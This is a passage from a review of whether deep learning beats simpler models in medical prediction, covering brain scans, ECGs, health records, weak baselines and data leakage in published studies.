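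Simple models can also do well at a second hospital. In *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on ten automatic ECG measurements plus age and sex to detect weak pumping, using an ejection fraction cut-off of 40%. At a hospital that supplied no training data, the AUROC was 0.90 for patients without atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and 0.81 for those with it. Both hospitals used ECG machines from the same manufacturer, so this was an easier test than UK Biobank was for the network.

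The results for weak pumping may not apply to other conditions. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks identified people with intermittent atrial fibrillation much better than measurements did, using an ECG recorded while their rhythm was normal. They also note that a network can work with the single-lead signal from a smartwatch, which lacks the full set of measurements.

Reading retinal photographs is one of deep learning's best-known successes. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 survey, credits Gulshan and colleagues with the first network to match experts at detecting diabetic eye disease that needs referral, with an AUROC of 0.99. It also describes a prospective primary care trial in which IDx-DR, an autonomous system, detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. US regulators approved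 the system. In a later test in another diabetes care system, the figures for referable disease were 91% and 84%. These results show that the networks are accurate enough to be useful, but not how much more accurate they are than simpler models, because they only measure agreement with a reference diagnosis.

Schulz and colleagues directly compared convolutional networks with simpler methods for classifying cancer from tissue slides, and the networks did better. They ran this comparison before drawing conclusions about brain scans, to check that their networks could beat simpler methods where they should.

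### The dispute over brain scans

Schulz and colleagues asked whether deep learning's advantage on everyday photographs carries over to brain scans. They divided UK Biobank volunteers into ten groups by age and sex, and trained models on up to 8,000 scans to identify a person's group. They used linear models, neural networks and kernel methods, which fit curved boundaries using a preset measure of similarity. For comparison, they trained the models to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing.

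With 8,000 training images, convolutional networks were more accurate than the best kernel method by 2.9 percentage points on digits and 3.4 on clothing, and kernel methods were more accurate than linear models. On brain scans, no type of model was clearly more accurate than the others. Using single slices through the middle of the brain, logistic regression assigned 36.1% to 37.6% of people to the right group, depending on the direction of the slice, and convolutional networks assigned 34.7% to 36.5%. Accuracy was still rising at 8,000 scans for all types of model, so the similar results did not mean that the models had reached their maximum accuracy.

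Schulz and colleagues suggest noise as one explanation. When they added random noise to the digit data, the lead of the kernel methods over the linear models shrank and eventually disappeared. A short calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the variation in each measurement is real and the rest is noise, and that all values follow bell curves. The most that noisy measurements can explain of an effect is then

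$$\lambda \;\text{ for one variable acting alone}, \qquad \lambda^2 \;\text{ for the product of two unrelated variables}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a model could recover up to 20% of the simple effect but only 4% of the interaction. Noise therefore makes every model less accurate and removes most of the advantage a flexible model could have over a linear one.

Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that most of these tests had given the networks summary measurements or single slices. Networks given such inputs cannot learn variables from the whole image, which is what they do best. The team trained networks on three-dimensional maps of grey matter from UK Biobank and gave the standard models the same maps, reduced to fewer numbers by one of three methods. With 10,000 training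 scans, the networks placed 58.2% of people in the correct group out of ten, compared with 51.2% for the best standard model.

The standard models' scores depended heavily on the reduction method. The best standard model scored 44.1%, 45.8% and 51.2% with the three methods. That range is as wide as the networks' lead, so a better reduction method might have closed more of the gap. But when Abrol and colleagues gave the standard models the variables that a network had learned, they performed as well as the network. This is good evidence that the advantage lay in the learned variables rather than in the final step of combining them.

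Abrol and colleagues also found a coding error in the one test where Schulz and colleagues had used whole scans. In that test, a three-dimensional network and a linear model had both apparently explained 61% of the variation in age. The usual formula for this share is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $y$ is a person's true age, $\hat{y}$ the predicted age and $\bar{y}$ the average true age. The code for the network had swapped true and predicted ages. The top of the fraction stays the same, but the bottom becomes the spread of the predicted ages, which is normally smaller, so the network's score came out too low. If its errors were unrelated to its predictions, an unexplained share $e$ gives a swapped score of $1 - e/(1-e)$. A swapped score of 0.61 then means that $e$ is 0.28 and the correct $R^2$ is about 0.72. The apparent tie was probably a clear win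 for the network.

The simpler model's input affects the gap even more. Three studies predicted sex from UK Biobank scans, using training sets of similar size. *Accurate brain age prediction with lightweight deep neural networks*, one of the three, introduced the three-dimensional network that Schulz and colleagues later tested.

| Study | Training scans | Network, % correct | Simpler model, % correct | Input of the simpler model |
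|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accurate brain age prediction* | 9,841 | 99.5 | 88.4 | summary measurements of brain structure |
| Schulz and colleagues | 8,000 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 1,024 combinations of all the voxels |
| Abrol and colleagues | 10,000 | 98.3 | 97.5 | reduced map of grey matter |

The network's lead in accuracy is 11 percentage points when the simpler model receives summary measurements, but only about 1 point when the simpler model receives a compressed version of the whole scan. Most of the larger gap seems to come from information that the summary measurements leave out. The remaining lead of about 1 point is small in absolute terms, but in the test by Schulz and colleagues the network's error rate was just over half the simpler model's (1.1% versus 2.0%).

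### From age and sex to diagnosis

Age and sex are convenient test targets because researchers know them for everyone, but doctors don't need a scan to learn them. Abrol and colleagues also predicted a clinical measure, the score on a 30-point test of cognitive function, in 828 people from ADNI, a study of Alzheimer's disease. The network's average error was 1.74 points, compared with 1.81 for the best standard model, a difference too small to matter for an individual patient.

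Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison on diagnosis in *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, using 18 public data sets. Their simpler model was a logistic regression on 178 measurements of the volume, surface area and thickness of brain regions. They compared it with a convolutional network and with transformers pre-trained on 69,878 scans. In pre-training, the transformers learned to reconstruct the missing parts of scans with 75% of their small blocks hidden. One version also learned to outline 39 brain regions.

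For Alzheimer's disease, the researchers trained the models on 1,453 people from ADNI and tested them on one internal and seven external groups. The transformer that had learned to outline brain regions had the highest AUROC in seven of the eight tests, but its lead over the regression and the convolutional network was significant in only one. No deep model significantly outperformed the regression in diagnosing Parkinson's disease or epilepsy, or in detecting a gene mutation in brain tumours. Some test sets were small (the one for the tumour mutation had only 106 scans), so a moderate lead could have failed to reach significance. The transformer's consistency across the Alzheimer's tests suggests it may have a small real advantage.

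In preliminary tests on ADNI, the plain convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.867 for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing, compared with 0.887 for the regression. Changing the network or the image size affected the score by more than this gap. A deeper network scored 0.838, and the original network scored 0.811 with larger images.

Yu and colleagues suspect that the deep models had too few patients to learn from, so they compared the models again at predicting age, for which they had 62,890 training scans. The transformer trained on brain regions was wrong by 2.54 years on average and the ordinary pre-trained transformer by 2.89 years. The linear model's error was one to two years larger. This is a substantial advantage for deep learning, although it was concentrated in people over 80.

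The convolutional network did worse than the linear model even with all these scans, probably more because of how it was set up than because of a general weakness in such networks. Its error must have been above 3.5 years, whereas the network of Abrol and colleagues had an average error of 2.94 years after training on 10,000 UK Biobank scans. A convolutional network also won a 2019 contest to predict age from brain scans, though *Brain-Age Prediction Using Shallow Machine Learning* describes simpler entries that were competitive.

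There is other evidence that networks need more patients before they outperform simpler models. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* compared the two approaches in predicting stroke severity from brain scans. Linear models were significantly better with 100 training patients, neither was better with 300, and deep learning was slightly better with 900. With 900, deep learning explained 36% of the variation in severity in one group of patients and 31% in another, compared with 34% and 29% for the linear models.

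Deep learning can still be useful for brain scans, despite the regression's strong results. The software that Yu and colleagues used to measure brain regions took about six hours per scan, while a trained network can work on the image directly. They recommend newer measuring software that uses deep learning. A hospital could then use a deep network to measure the brain and a regression to make the diagnosis.

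### Pre-trained models for scans and ECGs

Another way to combine the two approaches is to fit a regression to the outputs of a pre-trained network, as Wornow and colleagues did with health records. How well this works depends greatly on the network. *BrainG3N* (2026) compares four pre-trained brain models by fitting the same kind of simple model to their outputs for 35,309 scans. The AUROC for distinguishing eight disease groups ranged from 0.811 to 0.948. The paper's own model scored highest, so an independent test would be more convincing, but with a range this wide, a result for one pre-trained model is weak evidence about the others.

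Pre-training has clearer benefits for ECGs. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026), the best pre-trained model averaged an AUROC of 0.882 on six benchmarks, compared with 0.812 for the best convolutional network trained from scratch and 0.784 for the best transformer.

Part of the 0.070 lead may reflect the choice of baselines. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compared eight pre-trained models with S4, a network trained from scratch that carries a running summary along the signal. S4 usually ranked at least four places above a convolutional network also trained from scratch. Even against this stronger baseline, three of the pre-trained models were often significantly better at reading adult ECGs, while four generally were not.

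The three best models matched S4 trained on 250 to 1,000 labelled recordings while using only 11% to 62% as many. Larger models did not always do better. The model that ranked first most often across the different kinds of task has 3.8 million weights, while several of its rivals have around 90 million. Al-Masud and colleagues had trained that model themselves.

### Small cancer studies

Cancer imaging studies often have only a few hundred patients, which should favour measured features. Shui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Detecting Vessels Encapsulating Tumor Clusters*, pooled 31 studies of a pattern of blood vessels in liver cancer that is linked to a poor prognosis. Doctors need a tissue sample to confirm the pattern, so a reliable prediction from a scan could spare some patients a biopsy. The studies had 218 patients each on average. In validation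 data, the results for models based on images were:

| | Measured features with traditional models | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | 0.83 (0.80 to 0.86) | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) |
| Sensitivity, share of cases detected | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Specificity, share of others cleared | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The meta-analysis shows no obvious advantage for published deep models on this task, even though researchers in the field have strong reasons to report one. It does not show that radiomics is better, because the intervals overlap and the two columns come from different studies with different patients. Only five of the 31 studies used deep learning.

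Small samples affected the traditional models too. Their pooled AUROC was 0.93 in training data and 0.83 in validation. Shui and colleagues rated 14 of the 31 studies at high risk of bias because of sample size or related problems, such as a validation set of fewer than 100 patients or no external validation.

### Reading an image and predicting the future

Most of deep learning's clear wins are in detecting conditions already present when the image is taken, such as damage to the retina or cancer cells on a slide. Weak pumping of the heart is also present when an ECG is recorded, although cardiologists cannot reliably see it there. Future outcomes depend partly on later events that no image can contain. This lowers the maximum accuracy any model can reach and leaves less room for a deep network to outperform simpler models.

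The ECG benchmark of Al-Masud and colleagues is a partial test because it covers both kinds of task. Pre-training often gave a significant advantage in reading adult ECGs. For acute care outcomes (death, clinical deterioration and admission to intensive care), none of the eight pre-trained models was significantly better than S4. The ECG still contained useful information about future outcomes, and S4 reached an AUROC of 0.874 for death and 0.747 for intensive care admission. All these models are deep networks, so the benchmark tests whether the benefit of pre-training carries over from reading ECGs to predicting outcomes, but not whether deep learning keeps its lead over models built on measured features.

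In *Integrating Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Predicting Non-Surgical Root Canal Treatment*, Bennasar, Nadal-Martínez and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network on 108 dental X-rays taken before root canal treatment to predict whether the tooth would heal. Follow-up lasted at least nine years. The network's performance did not differ significantly from that of a random forest that used only clinical variables. A logistic regression that combined the network's prediction with the clinical variables was 78% accurate, compared with 77% for the random forest.

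Bennasar and colleagues' own tests do not support their conclusion that image-based models predict better than clinical variables. The study also cannot establish that the two predict equally well, because with about 108 patients, a difference in accuracy would normally have to exceed 10 percentage points to be significant.

In one system for forecasting how a brain will age, deep learning was valuable for representing the scan but added little to the forecast. *MRExtrap* (2025) compresses a brain scan into a list of numbers, moves those numbers forward in a straight line, and converts the result back into a predicted scan. In 178 people, the researchers used one scan to predict the next, two to four years later. Moving everyone's numbers forward at the average rate in the training data worked about as well as using a deep network to estimate each person's own rate.

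## Weak baselines

A baseline is weak when researchers could have made it more accurate with the data, time and care they gave the new model. The new model's lead over it may be real, but part of that lead does not come from the new algorithm.

### How a baseline loses accuracy

Giving the baseline fewer or less predictive variables can create a large gap by itself. *Admission laboratory parameters for early risk stratification after aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* tested several sets of variables in patients with bleeding from a burst brain artery, 107 of whom died in hospital. Laboratory tests alone predicted death with an AUROC of 0.694, and clinical variables alone with 0.821. If a study gave the laboratory tests to a regression and the clinical variables to a network, it could report a gap of 0.127 even if the two algorithms were equally good. But extra variables matter only if they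 add information, and adding laboratory and scan results to the clinical variables raised the AUROC by only 0.006.

A different problem with existing scores is that their weights suited patients from an earlier time and place. Suppose a score gives equal weight to two unrelated blood tests that follow bell curves. Among today's patients, those with and without the outcome differ on average by 0.3 standard deviations on one test and 0.9 on the other. The score has an AUROC of 0.73, while a regression that re-estimates the two weights reaches 0.75. Recalibrating the total score, as Le Gall and colleagues did with SAPS II, would not change this gap because patients would be ranked in the same order.

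In *Optimal intensive care outcome prediction over time using machine learning*, a logistic regression fitted to the study's own patients outperformed APACHE-II, an older intensive care score, even though the regression had no information on chronic disease. Deep learning outperformed both, but its lead over the regression was smaller than its lead over APACHE-II.

Cutting a continuous variable into categories also discards information. Suppose a blood marker follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients with and without the outcome, and the two averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. If an analyst replaces the marker with "high" or "low", with the cut halfway between the averages, the AUROC changes as follows:

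$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{cut}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $d = 1$, the raw marker has an AUROC of 0.76 and the high-or-low version has 0.69. A network given the raw marker would therefore have an AUROC 0.07 higher than a regression given the high-or-low version, but so would a regression given the raw marker. Some of the regressions in the 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues were given categories instead of raw values.

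A regression with many columns also needs regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights. If 100 useless columns on the same scale are added to the same marker, with its AUROC of 0.76, the regression might by chance give each of them a weight a tenth as large as the marker's. Together they would then add as much random variation to the predictions as the marker does, and the AUROC would fall to 0.69. A penalty that sets small weights to zero would recover most of the loss. The right strength of penalty depends on the data, so researchers have to tune it, and software defaults may be far off.

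Unequal effort is harder to see in a published paper. If a team spends months on a network and an afternoon on the regression, the accuracy gap partly reflects the difference in effort. Trying many networks and reporting the best one gives the network a further advantage due to chance.

### Google's 2018 study of health records

A well-known study by Google and three US universities shows how much depends on the baseline. The researchers trained deep networks on 216,221 hospital stays in San Francisco and Chicago. Rajkomar and Oren (2018), in *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records*, announced these AUROCs:

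| Outcome | Deep learning | Traditional model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

The study itself reports results separately for each hospital. For death, deep learning scored 0.95 at the first hospital and 0.93 at the second, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for the traditional model. The gaps were therefore 0.10 and 0.07. The announced gap of 0.09 is the difference between deep learning's better score, from the first hospital, and the traditional model's better score, from the second.

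The deep and traditional models received very different data. The traditional model for predicting death was a logistic regression on 28 variables: blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and 24 common laboratory tests. The deep models used the whole record, which at the Chicago hospital included doctors' notes. *Journal Club*, a slide presentation about the study (Tangchitnob, 2023), puts the average record at 137,882 pieces of data at admission and 216,744 at discharge. The deep learning result was also an average of three types of network, while the baseline was a single regression.

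Rajkomar and Oren call the baseline for long stays "traditional logistic regression", which makes the gap look like a weakness of the algorithm. But the researchers also gave logistic regression all the available variables and reported the results in the study's supplement. Tangchitnob describes two versions, a simple one that ignored when events happened and an enhanced one that sorted them into five periods, from the past day to more than a year ago. The enhanced version could therefore give a recent blood test a different weight from an old one.

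*Language Models Are An Effective Representation Learning Technique For Electronic Health Record* (Steinberg, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes these regressions' results on all three outcomes as very close to those of the networks or within the margin of error. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (Suttaket, Vardhan and Kok, 2024) cites the same results as evidence that logistic regression often matches deep learning on health records, and notes that the table reporting them is on the fourth-to-last page of the supplement.

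With a regression on the full record, the gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A_{\text{deep, full}} - A_{\text{LR, 28}}}_{\text{reported gap}} = \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{LR, full}} - A_{\text{LR, 28}}\right)}_{\text{more data}} + \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{deep, full}} - A_{\text{LR, full}}\right)}_{\text{algorithm}}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC and LR is logistic regression. Suppose, for illustration, that "very close" means the full regression had an AUROC 0.02 lower than the networks' for predicting death. More data would then account for 0.08 of the 0.10 gap at one hospital and 0.05 of the 0.07 gap at the other, and the algorithm would account for the remaining 0.02 at each.

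A lead of 0.02 at this level would still be useful, although some of it could come from averaging three networks, as in the intensive care study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues. The Google researchers tested their models on a tenth of the hospital stays, which would include about 490 deaths, too few to establish a lead of 0.01 at either hospital.

Suttaket and colleagues suggest that the networks gained so little from the algorithm because many entries in a health record are already highly informative. HbA1c, for example, is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar, and decades of research support its use as a marker of diabetes. A network's ability to learn useful features from raw data adds less when the data consist of such tests.

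### The case for the 28-variable baseline

The Google researchers' argument was partly about labour. Rajkomar and Oren wanted a method that hospitals could apply to any important outcome without selecting variables by hand or reconciling the different ways hospitals record them. According to Tangchitnob's slides, 80% of the effort goes into cleaning, merging and customising data. The slides also cite a review of 107 prediction models based on health records, in which the median model used only 27 variables. By that standard, a regression on 28 variables represented ordinary practice fairly well.

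Comparing a new system with ordinary practice also shows how much a hospital would gain by replacing its current model. Tangchitnob gives the number of patients that doctors would have to evaluate for each correctly predicted death. At one hospital it was 7.4 with deep learning and 14.3 with the 28-variable model, and at the other it was 8.0 and 15.4. Both models were set to catch 80% of deaths, so deep learning would roughly halve the number of alerts without missing more deaths.

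The argument about labour is weaker as a case for deep learning, because the full-record regressions did not need hand-picked variables either. A hospital could have obtained most of the AUROC gain by processing its records automatically and fitting a regression to the result. The networks did save one step, since they could learn from the timing of events without anyone choosing the five periods. Rajkomar and Oren's announcement does not mention the full-record regressions, so readers could not have learned from it how close the simpler method came.

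### A large gap in predicting liver failure

In *Development and Internal Multicenter Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting…*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare a neural network with logistic regression for predicting liver failure after liver cancer surgery. They studied 498 patients at six Chinese hospitals, using 349 for training, 75 for tuning and 74 for testing. In the test group, 19 patients developed liver failure that needed treatment. The network's AUROC was 0.906 and logistic regression's was 0.773, a gap of 0.133.

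The paper gives conflicting accounts of which variables each model used. The methods section states that both models used the same final set, but also that the network received the full set of clinical variables. The results section states that the regression used the significant predictors from a multivariable analysis. Chen and colleagues mark five variables as final predictors: clotting time, blood loss, the extent of the operation, and two liver scores (MELD and ALBI).

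Other details suggest that the network used more variables than these five. Chen and colleagues list blood albumin among the network's most influential variables, and they removed the length of the operation from its inputs in a later test. Neither variable had passed the initial screening for the regression. If the regression used only the five marked predictors, it also lacked five others that were significant in the same multivariable analysis. One of these, the Child-Pugh liver score, had a lower p-value than any of the five that Chen and colleagues kept.

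Leaving out just two variables, blood loss and the length of the operation, lowered the network's AUROC from 0.906 to 0.821. The reduced network still outscored the regression by 0.048, even though the regression apparently included blood loss. The network's remaining variables, its algorithm or chance could each explain that lead.

The way Chen and colleagues chose variables may also have weakened the regression. They kept those with a p-value below 0.05 when tested one at a time, then removed more by backward selection, which drops the least useful variable at each step. This is a common way to look for risk factors, but it can discard useful predictors. With only 78 cases of liver failure in the training group, a variable could improve the predictions without reaching significance. Chen and colleagues describe tuning the network with a grid search, which tries many combinations of settings,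 but they do not describe a penalty, tuning or curved relationships for the regression. They may have done more than they describe.

The difference is much smaller on other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. The network scored 0.133 and the regression 0.140. Giving every test patient the group's average risk would score 0.191. The near-tie is compatible with the network's lead in ranking, because Chen and colleagues gave patients with liver failure extra weight when training the network. Such weighting tends to push predicted risks too high, which worsens the Brier score but need not affect the ranking.

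Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The network's sensitivity of 0.813 and specificity of 0.873 imply about 15 correct alarms and 7 false ones among the 74 test patients, or a precision of 0.69, but Chen and colleagues report 0.838. For the regression, the implied precision is 0.51 and the reported precision is 0.721. These discrepancies make the results less trustworthy, but they don't explain the gap between the models because they affect both.

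The small test group adds uncertainty. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.81 to 1.00 for the network's AUROC and 0.64 to 0.91 for the regression's. The network led by a similar margin in the tuning group (0.892 against 0.757), which is some evidence that it performs better, although Chen and colleagues had used those patients to choose the network's settings.

Chen and colleagues attribute the network's lead to complex interactions between variables, but their comparison cannot show whether the lead comes from those interactions or from a difference in inputs. Fitting a penalised logistic regression to all the network's variables would take seconds and show how much of the gap remains. Boosted trees fitted to the same variables would be a further check. Chen and colleagues instead compare their network with boosted trees from two earlier studies, which reported AUROCs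 of 0.863 and 0.822 in different patients.

### Older networks as weak baselines

In medical imaging, the weak baseline can itself be a deep network. A convolutional network called U-Net has long been a standard method for segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour on a scan. The nnU-Net software adapts U-Net to each data set, for example by adjusting the resolution and the size of the image blocks the network processes. Many later papers reported that transformers and other new designs did better.

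Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) retested these designs in *nnU-Net Revisited* and found that many of the claims did not hold up. They blamed inadequate baselines, too few data sets and unequal computing resources. In their own tests, the best results came from U-Net-type convolutional networks, run within nnU-Net and enlarged to use modern hardware. This shows that a new architecture's published lead can come from better configuration or a larger model. It does not reduce deep learning's lead over measured features, because the dispute was between deep networks.

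### A fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same patients, the same variables and a similar tuning effort for both models. If a new model comes with new data, researchers can cross the two by testing both algorithms on both sets of variables. The AUROCs in this example are invented:

| | 28 variables | Whole record |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.81 | 0.89 |

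A paper that compared only the regression on 28 variables with the network on the whole record would report a gap of 0.09. If the regression is first given the whole record, the extra data adds 0.06 and switching to the network then adds 0.03. If the network replaces the regression first, the switch adds 0.01 and the extra data then adds 0.08. The splits differ because the network makes better use of the whole record than the regression does, which a single split would not show. For a hospital that already has the whole record in usable form, the relevant gain from the network is 0.03.

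The Google study published results for three of the four combinations of model and input data. It did not report a network trained on only the 28 variables, so its results cannot show how much of the algorithm's contribution depended on having the whole record.

Steinberg and colleagues used a larger crossed design to predict five outcomes from Stanford health records. They converted the records into columns in four ways: count features, two methods borrowed from text analysis, and an early version of CLMBR, the pre-trained record model. They then trained both logistic regression and boosted trees on each version. The count features were a serious baseline, since the researchers tried them with and without time windows and with and without broader categories of codes.

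The tuning was also reasonably even. Steinberg and colleagues tried 13 penalty strengths for logistic regression, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{6}$, and nine combinations of learning rate and tree size for boosted trees. They chose settings using data from the first half of 2016 and tested the models on predictions from August 2016 to August 2017. For further comparison, they trained a separate network directly on each outcome and tuned each one.

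CLMBR-type representations improved the AUROC by 3.5% on average over standard baselines, and by 19% when few patient records were available for training. This is good evidence for pre-training, because the same two algorithms made the final predictions from every representation of the data. But the result depends on the quality of the count features, and better count features later helped reverse the ranking on EHRSHOT.

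Models trained on the same source of data may still receive different information. *Combining structured and unstructured data for predictive models* tested several algorithms on different types of hospital data. Adding doctors' notes raised the AUROC of two deep models for predicting death in hospital by 0.043 and 0.034. Every type of model did significantly better with all the data than with just the notes or just the structured data. The deep models also outperformed logistic regression and random forests, but these simpler models received summaries of measurements that the deep models could follow over time. Giving the simpler models richer summaries, such as the trend over the past six hours, would show how much of the deep models' lead came from information about timing that simpler models could also have used.

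Equal tuning is harder to define than an equal set of variables. Thirteen settings may be plenty for a regression with one penalty to choose, but too few for a network whose depth, width and learning rate all matter. Equal computing time can also favor the regression, which may finish its whole search before a network has trained once. A sensible rule is to tune each model until further searching no longer improves its results on the tuning patients, and to report how many settings each model needed.

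Logistic regression on raw pixels is a poor baseline, so researchers cannot usefully fill every cell of the table for images. They can instead give the simpler model the best available measurements, as Hughes and colleagues did with ECGs, or the variables a network has learned, as Abrol and colleagues did with brain scans.

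## Data leakage

Data leakage can distort the accuracy gap between two models even when both are given the same patients, variables and tuning effort. Leakage usually raises the score of every affected model, but not always by the same amount.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals probably miss many cases, because most of the reviews checked only the text of the papers and not the code. They may also include some papers without leakage, because the 48 studies counted from the 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues include those whose validation was merely unclear. Another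 156 of the 648 papers come from a single review of legal prediction.

The preprint of the survey, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), sorts leakage into eight types in three groups:

| Problem | Types of leakage |
|---|---|
| Poor separation of training and test data | no test set; processing all the data together; choosing variables on all the data; duplicate rows |
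| Inputs the model should not have | variables that stand in for the outcome or become known only later |
| Test data that do not match the claim | training on data from after the test period; the same or related patients on both sides; an unrepresentative test sample |

An unrepresentative test sample is closer to a poor choice of data set than to leakage in the sense used here.

### The same patient on both sides of the split

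Researchers often cut a three-dimensional brain scan into flat slices, which gives them more training images and lets them use networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring slices look almost the same. If researchers assign slices to training and testing at random, a network can match a test slice to a training slice from the same person and return that person's diagnosis without learning anything about the disease.

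Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, deliberately introduced data leakage to measure its effect. They trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 129 slices per scan, and set aside 200 people as a final test set. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the percentage of patients classified correctly and the percentage of healthy people classified correctly. The simpler model is a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, uses a weighted sum of its inputs.

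| Model | Split | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on slices | by slice (leak) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Network on slices | by person | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 3D network on the hippocampus | by person | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Linear model on grey matter maps | by person | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The slice network appeared to beat the linear model by 0.12 with the leak, but trailed it by 0.13 on the final test set. Splitting by slice could not have inflated the linear model's score, because that model received one whole-brain map per person. The three-dimensional network matched the linear model without any leak, so the slice network's poor result reflects the use of slices, not a general weakness of deep learning.

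Wen and colleagues also checked 32 published studies that used convolutional networks on such scans. They found clear leakage in six and could not rule it out in another ten, which described their methods too vaguely. Studies with no detected leak typically reported accuracies of 0.76 to 0.91 for this diagnosis, while several of the other studies reported 0.96 or more. Two teams later ran the public code of a study that had reported 0.99, and both got 0.82.

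Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, found a similar effect in optical coherence tomography, which produces stacks of tissue images only micrometres apart. They trained the same small convolutional network after splitting each data set in two ways:

| Data set | AUROC, split by image | AUROC, split by patient or scan |
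|---|---|---|
| Retina, Srinivasan | 0.985 | 0.817 |
| Retina, Kermany version 2 | 0.953 | 0.890 |
| Retina, Kermany version 3 | 0.950 | 0.911 |
| Breast tissue, AIIMS | 1.000 | 0.996 |

The inflation in AUROC ranges from 0.004 to 0.168. It is smallest for breast tissue, where the network's near-perfect performance left little room to improve. Even there, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 93.5% with the correct split, so a leak can go unnoticed when AUROC is near its maximum.

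Even careful researchers can have this problem if they use a dataset that comes with a faulty split. The Kermany retinal images are among the most downloaded in the field, and their publishers supplied version 2 already divided into training and test sets. Tampu and colleagues found a 92% overlap between the two sets. A network's AUROC was 0.993 with that split and 0.890 with a correct one. Version 3 removed the overlap.

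### Processing all the patients before the split

When an outcome is rare, researchers often use oversampling, which adds copies of patients with the outcome until there are as many patients with it as without it. This is legitimate if they copy only training patients. If they copy patients before splitting the data, copies of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have the outcome. An analyst copies each of them to 19 rows, which gives 950 rows with the outcome and 950 without, and then sends a random 80% of the rows to training and 20% to testing. A test row with the outcome has 18 twins, each with a 20% chance of also being in the test set. The chance that all 18 are there, leaving no twin in training, is about

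$$0.2^{18} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-13}$$

In practice, the training set contains about 14 copies of every test patient with the outcome and none of the test patients without it. A model that memorises its training rows can therefore assign a high risk to test patients who match one of those rows and a low risk to the rest. Its AUROC would be 1.0 even if every predictor were random noise.

A logistic regression with ten coefficients cannot memorise 50 patients. It still overfits a little, and the copies let this overfitting raise its test score, but a rough calculation for ten columns of noise gives an AUROC of only about 0.6. The study would therefore report an accuracy gap of about 0.4, even though neither model would do better than chance on new patients.

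A popular method called SMOTE creates artificial patients instead of exact copies. It picks two similar patients with the outcome, $x_a$ and $x_b$, and places a new one at a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_a + u\,(x_b - x_a), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

If SMOTE is applied before the split and $x_b$ ends up in the test set, the training set may contain several artificial patients close to $x_b$. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, tested this on 10,000 simulated patients with five random variables and an outcome assigned at random to 10% of them. The AUROC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split and 0.48, about the same as guessing, when they applied it after.

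They then turned to research on predicting preterm birth from the electrical activity of the womb. Many teams had used the same public set of 300 recordings, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended early, and several had reported near-perfect results. Of the 24 machine-learning studies that Vandewiele and colleagues found, 11 appeared to have oversampled before splitting. They rebuilt all 11, and these six had reported an AUROC for the full set of recordings:

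| Method | Reported AUROC | Rebuilt with the leak | Rebuilt without the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.608 |
| Support vector machine, another oversampler | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.543 |
| Boosted trees (AdaBoost) | 0.986 | 0.961 | 0.574 |
| Random forest | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.470 |
| Neural network | 0.940 | 0.956 | 0.507 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.624 |

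The studies used different variables, so the table can't be used to rank the algorithms. Even with the best oversampling method and tuning, the highest AUROC among the 11 rebuilt models was 0.653. The evidence against the original studies is indirect, because Vandewiele and colleagues had to fill in missing details of the methods. But they filled them in as favourably as possible, and the near-perfect scores still appeared only with the leak.

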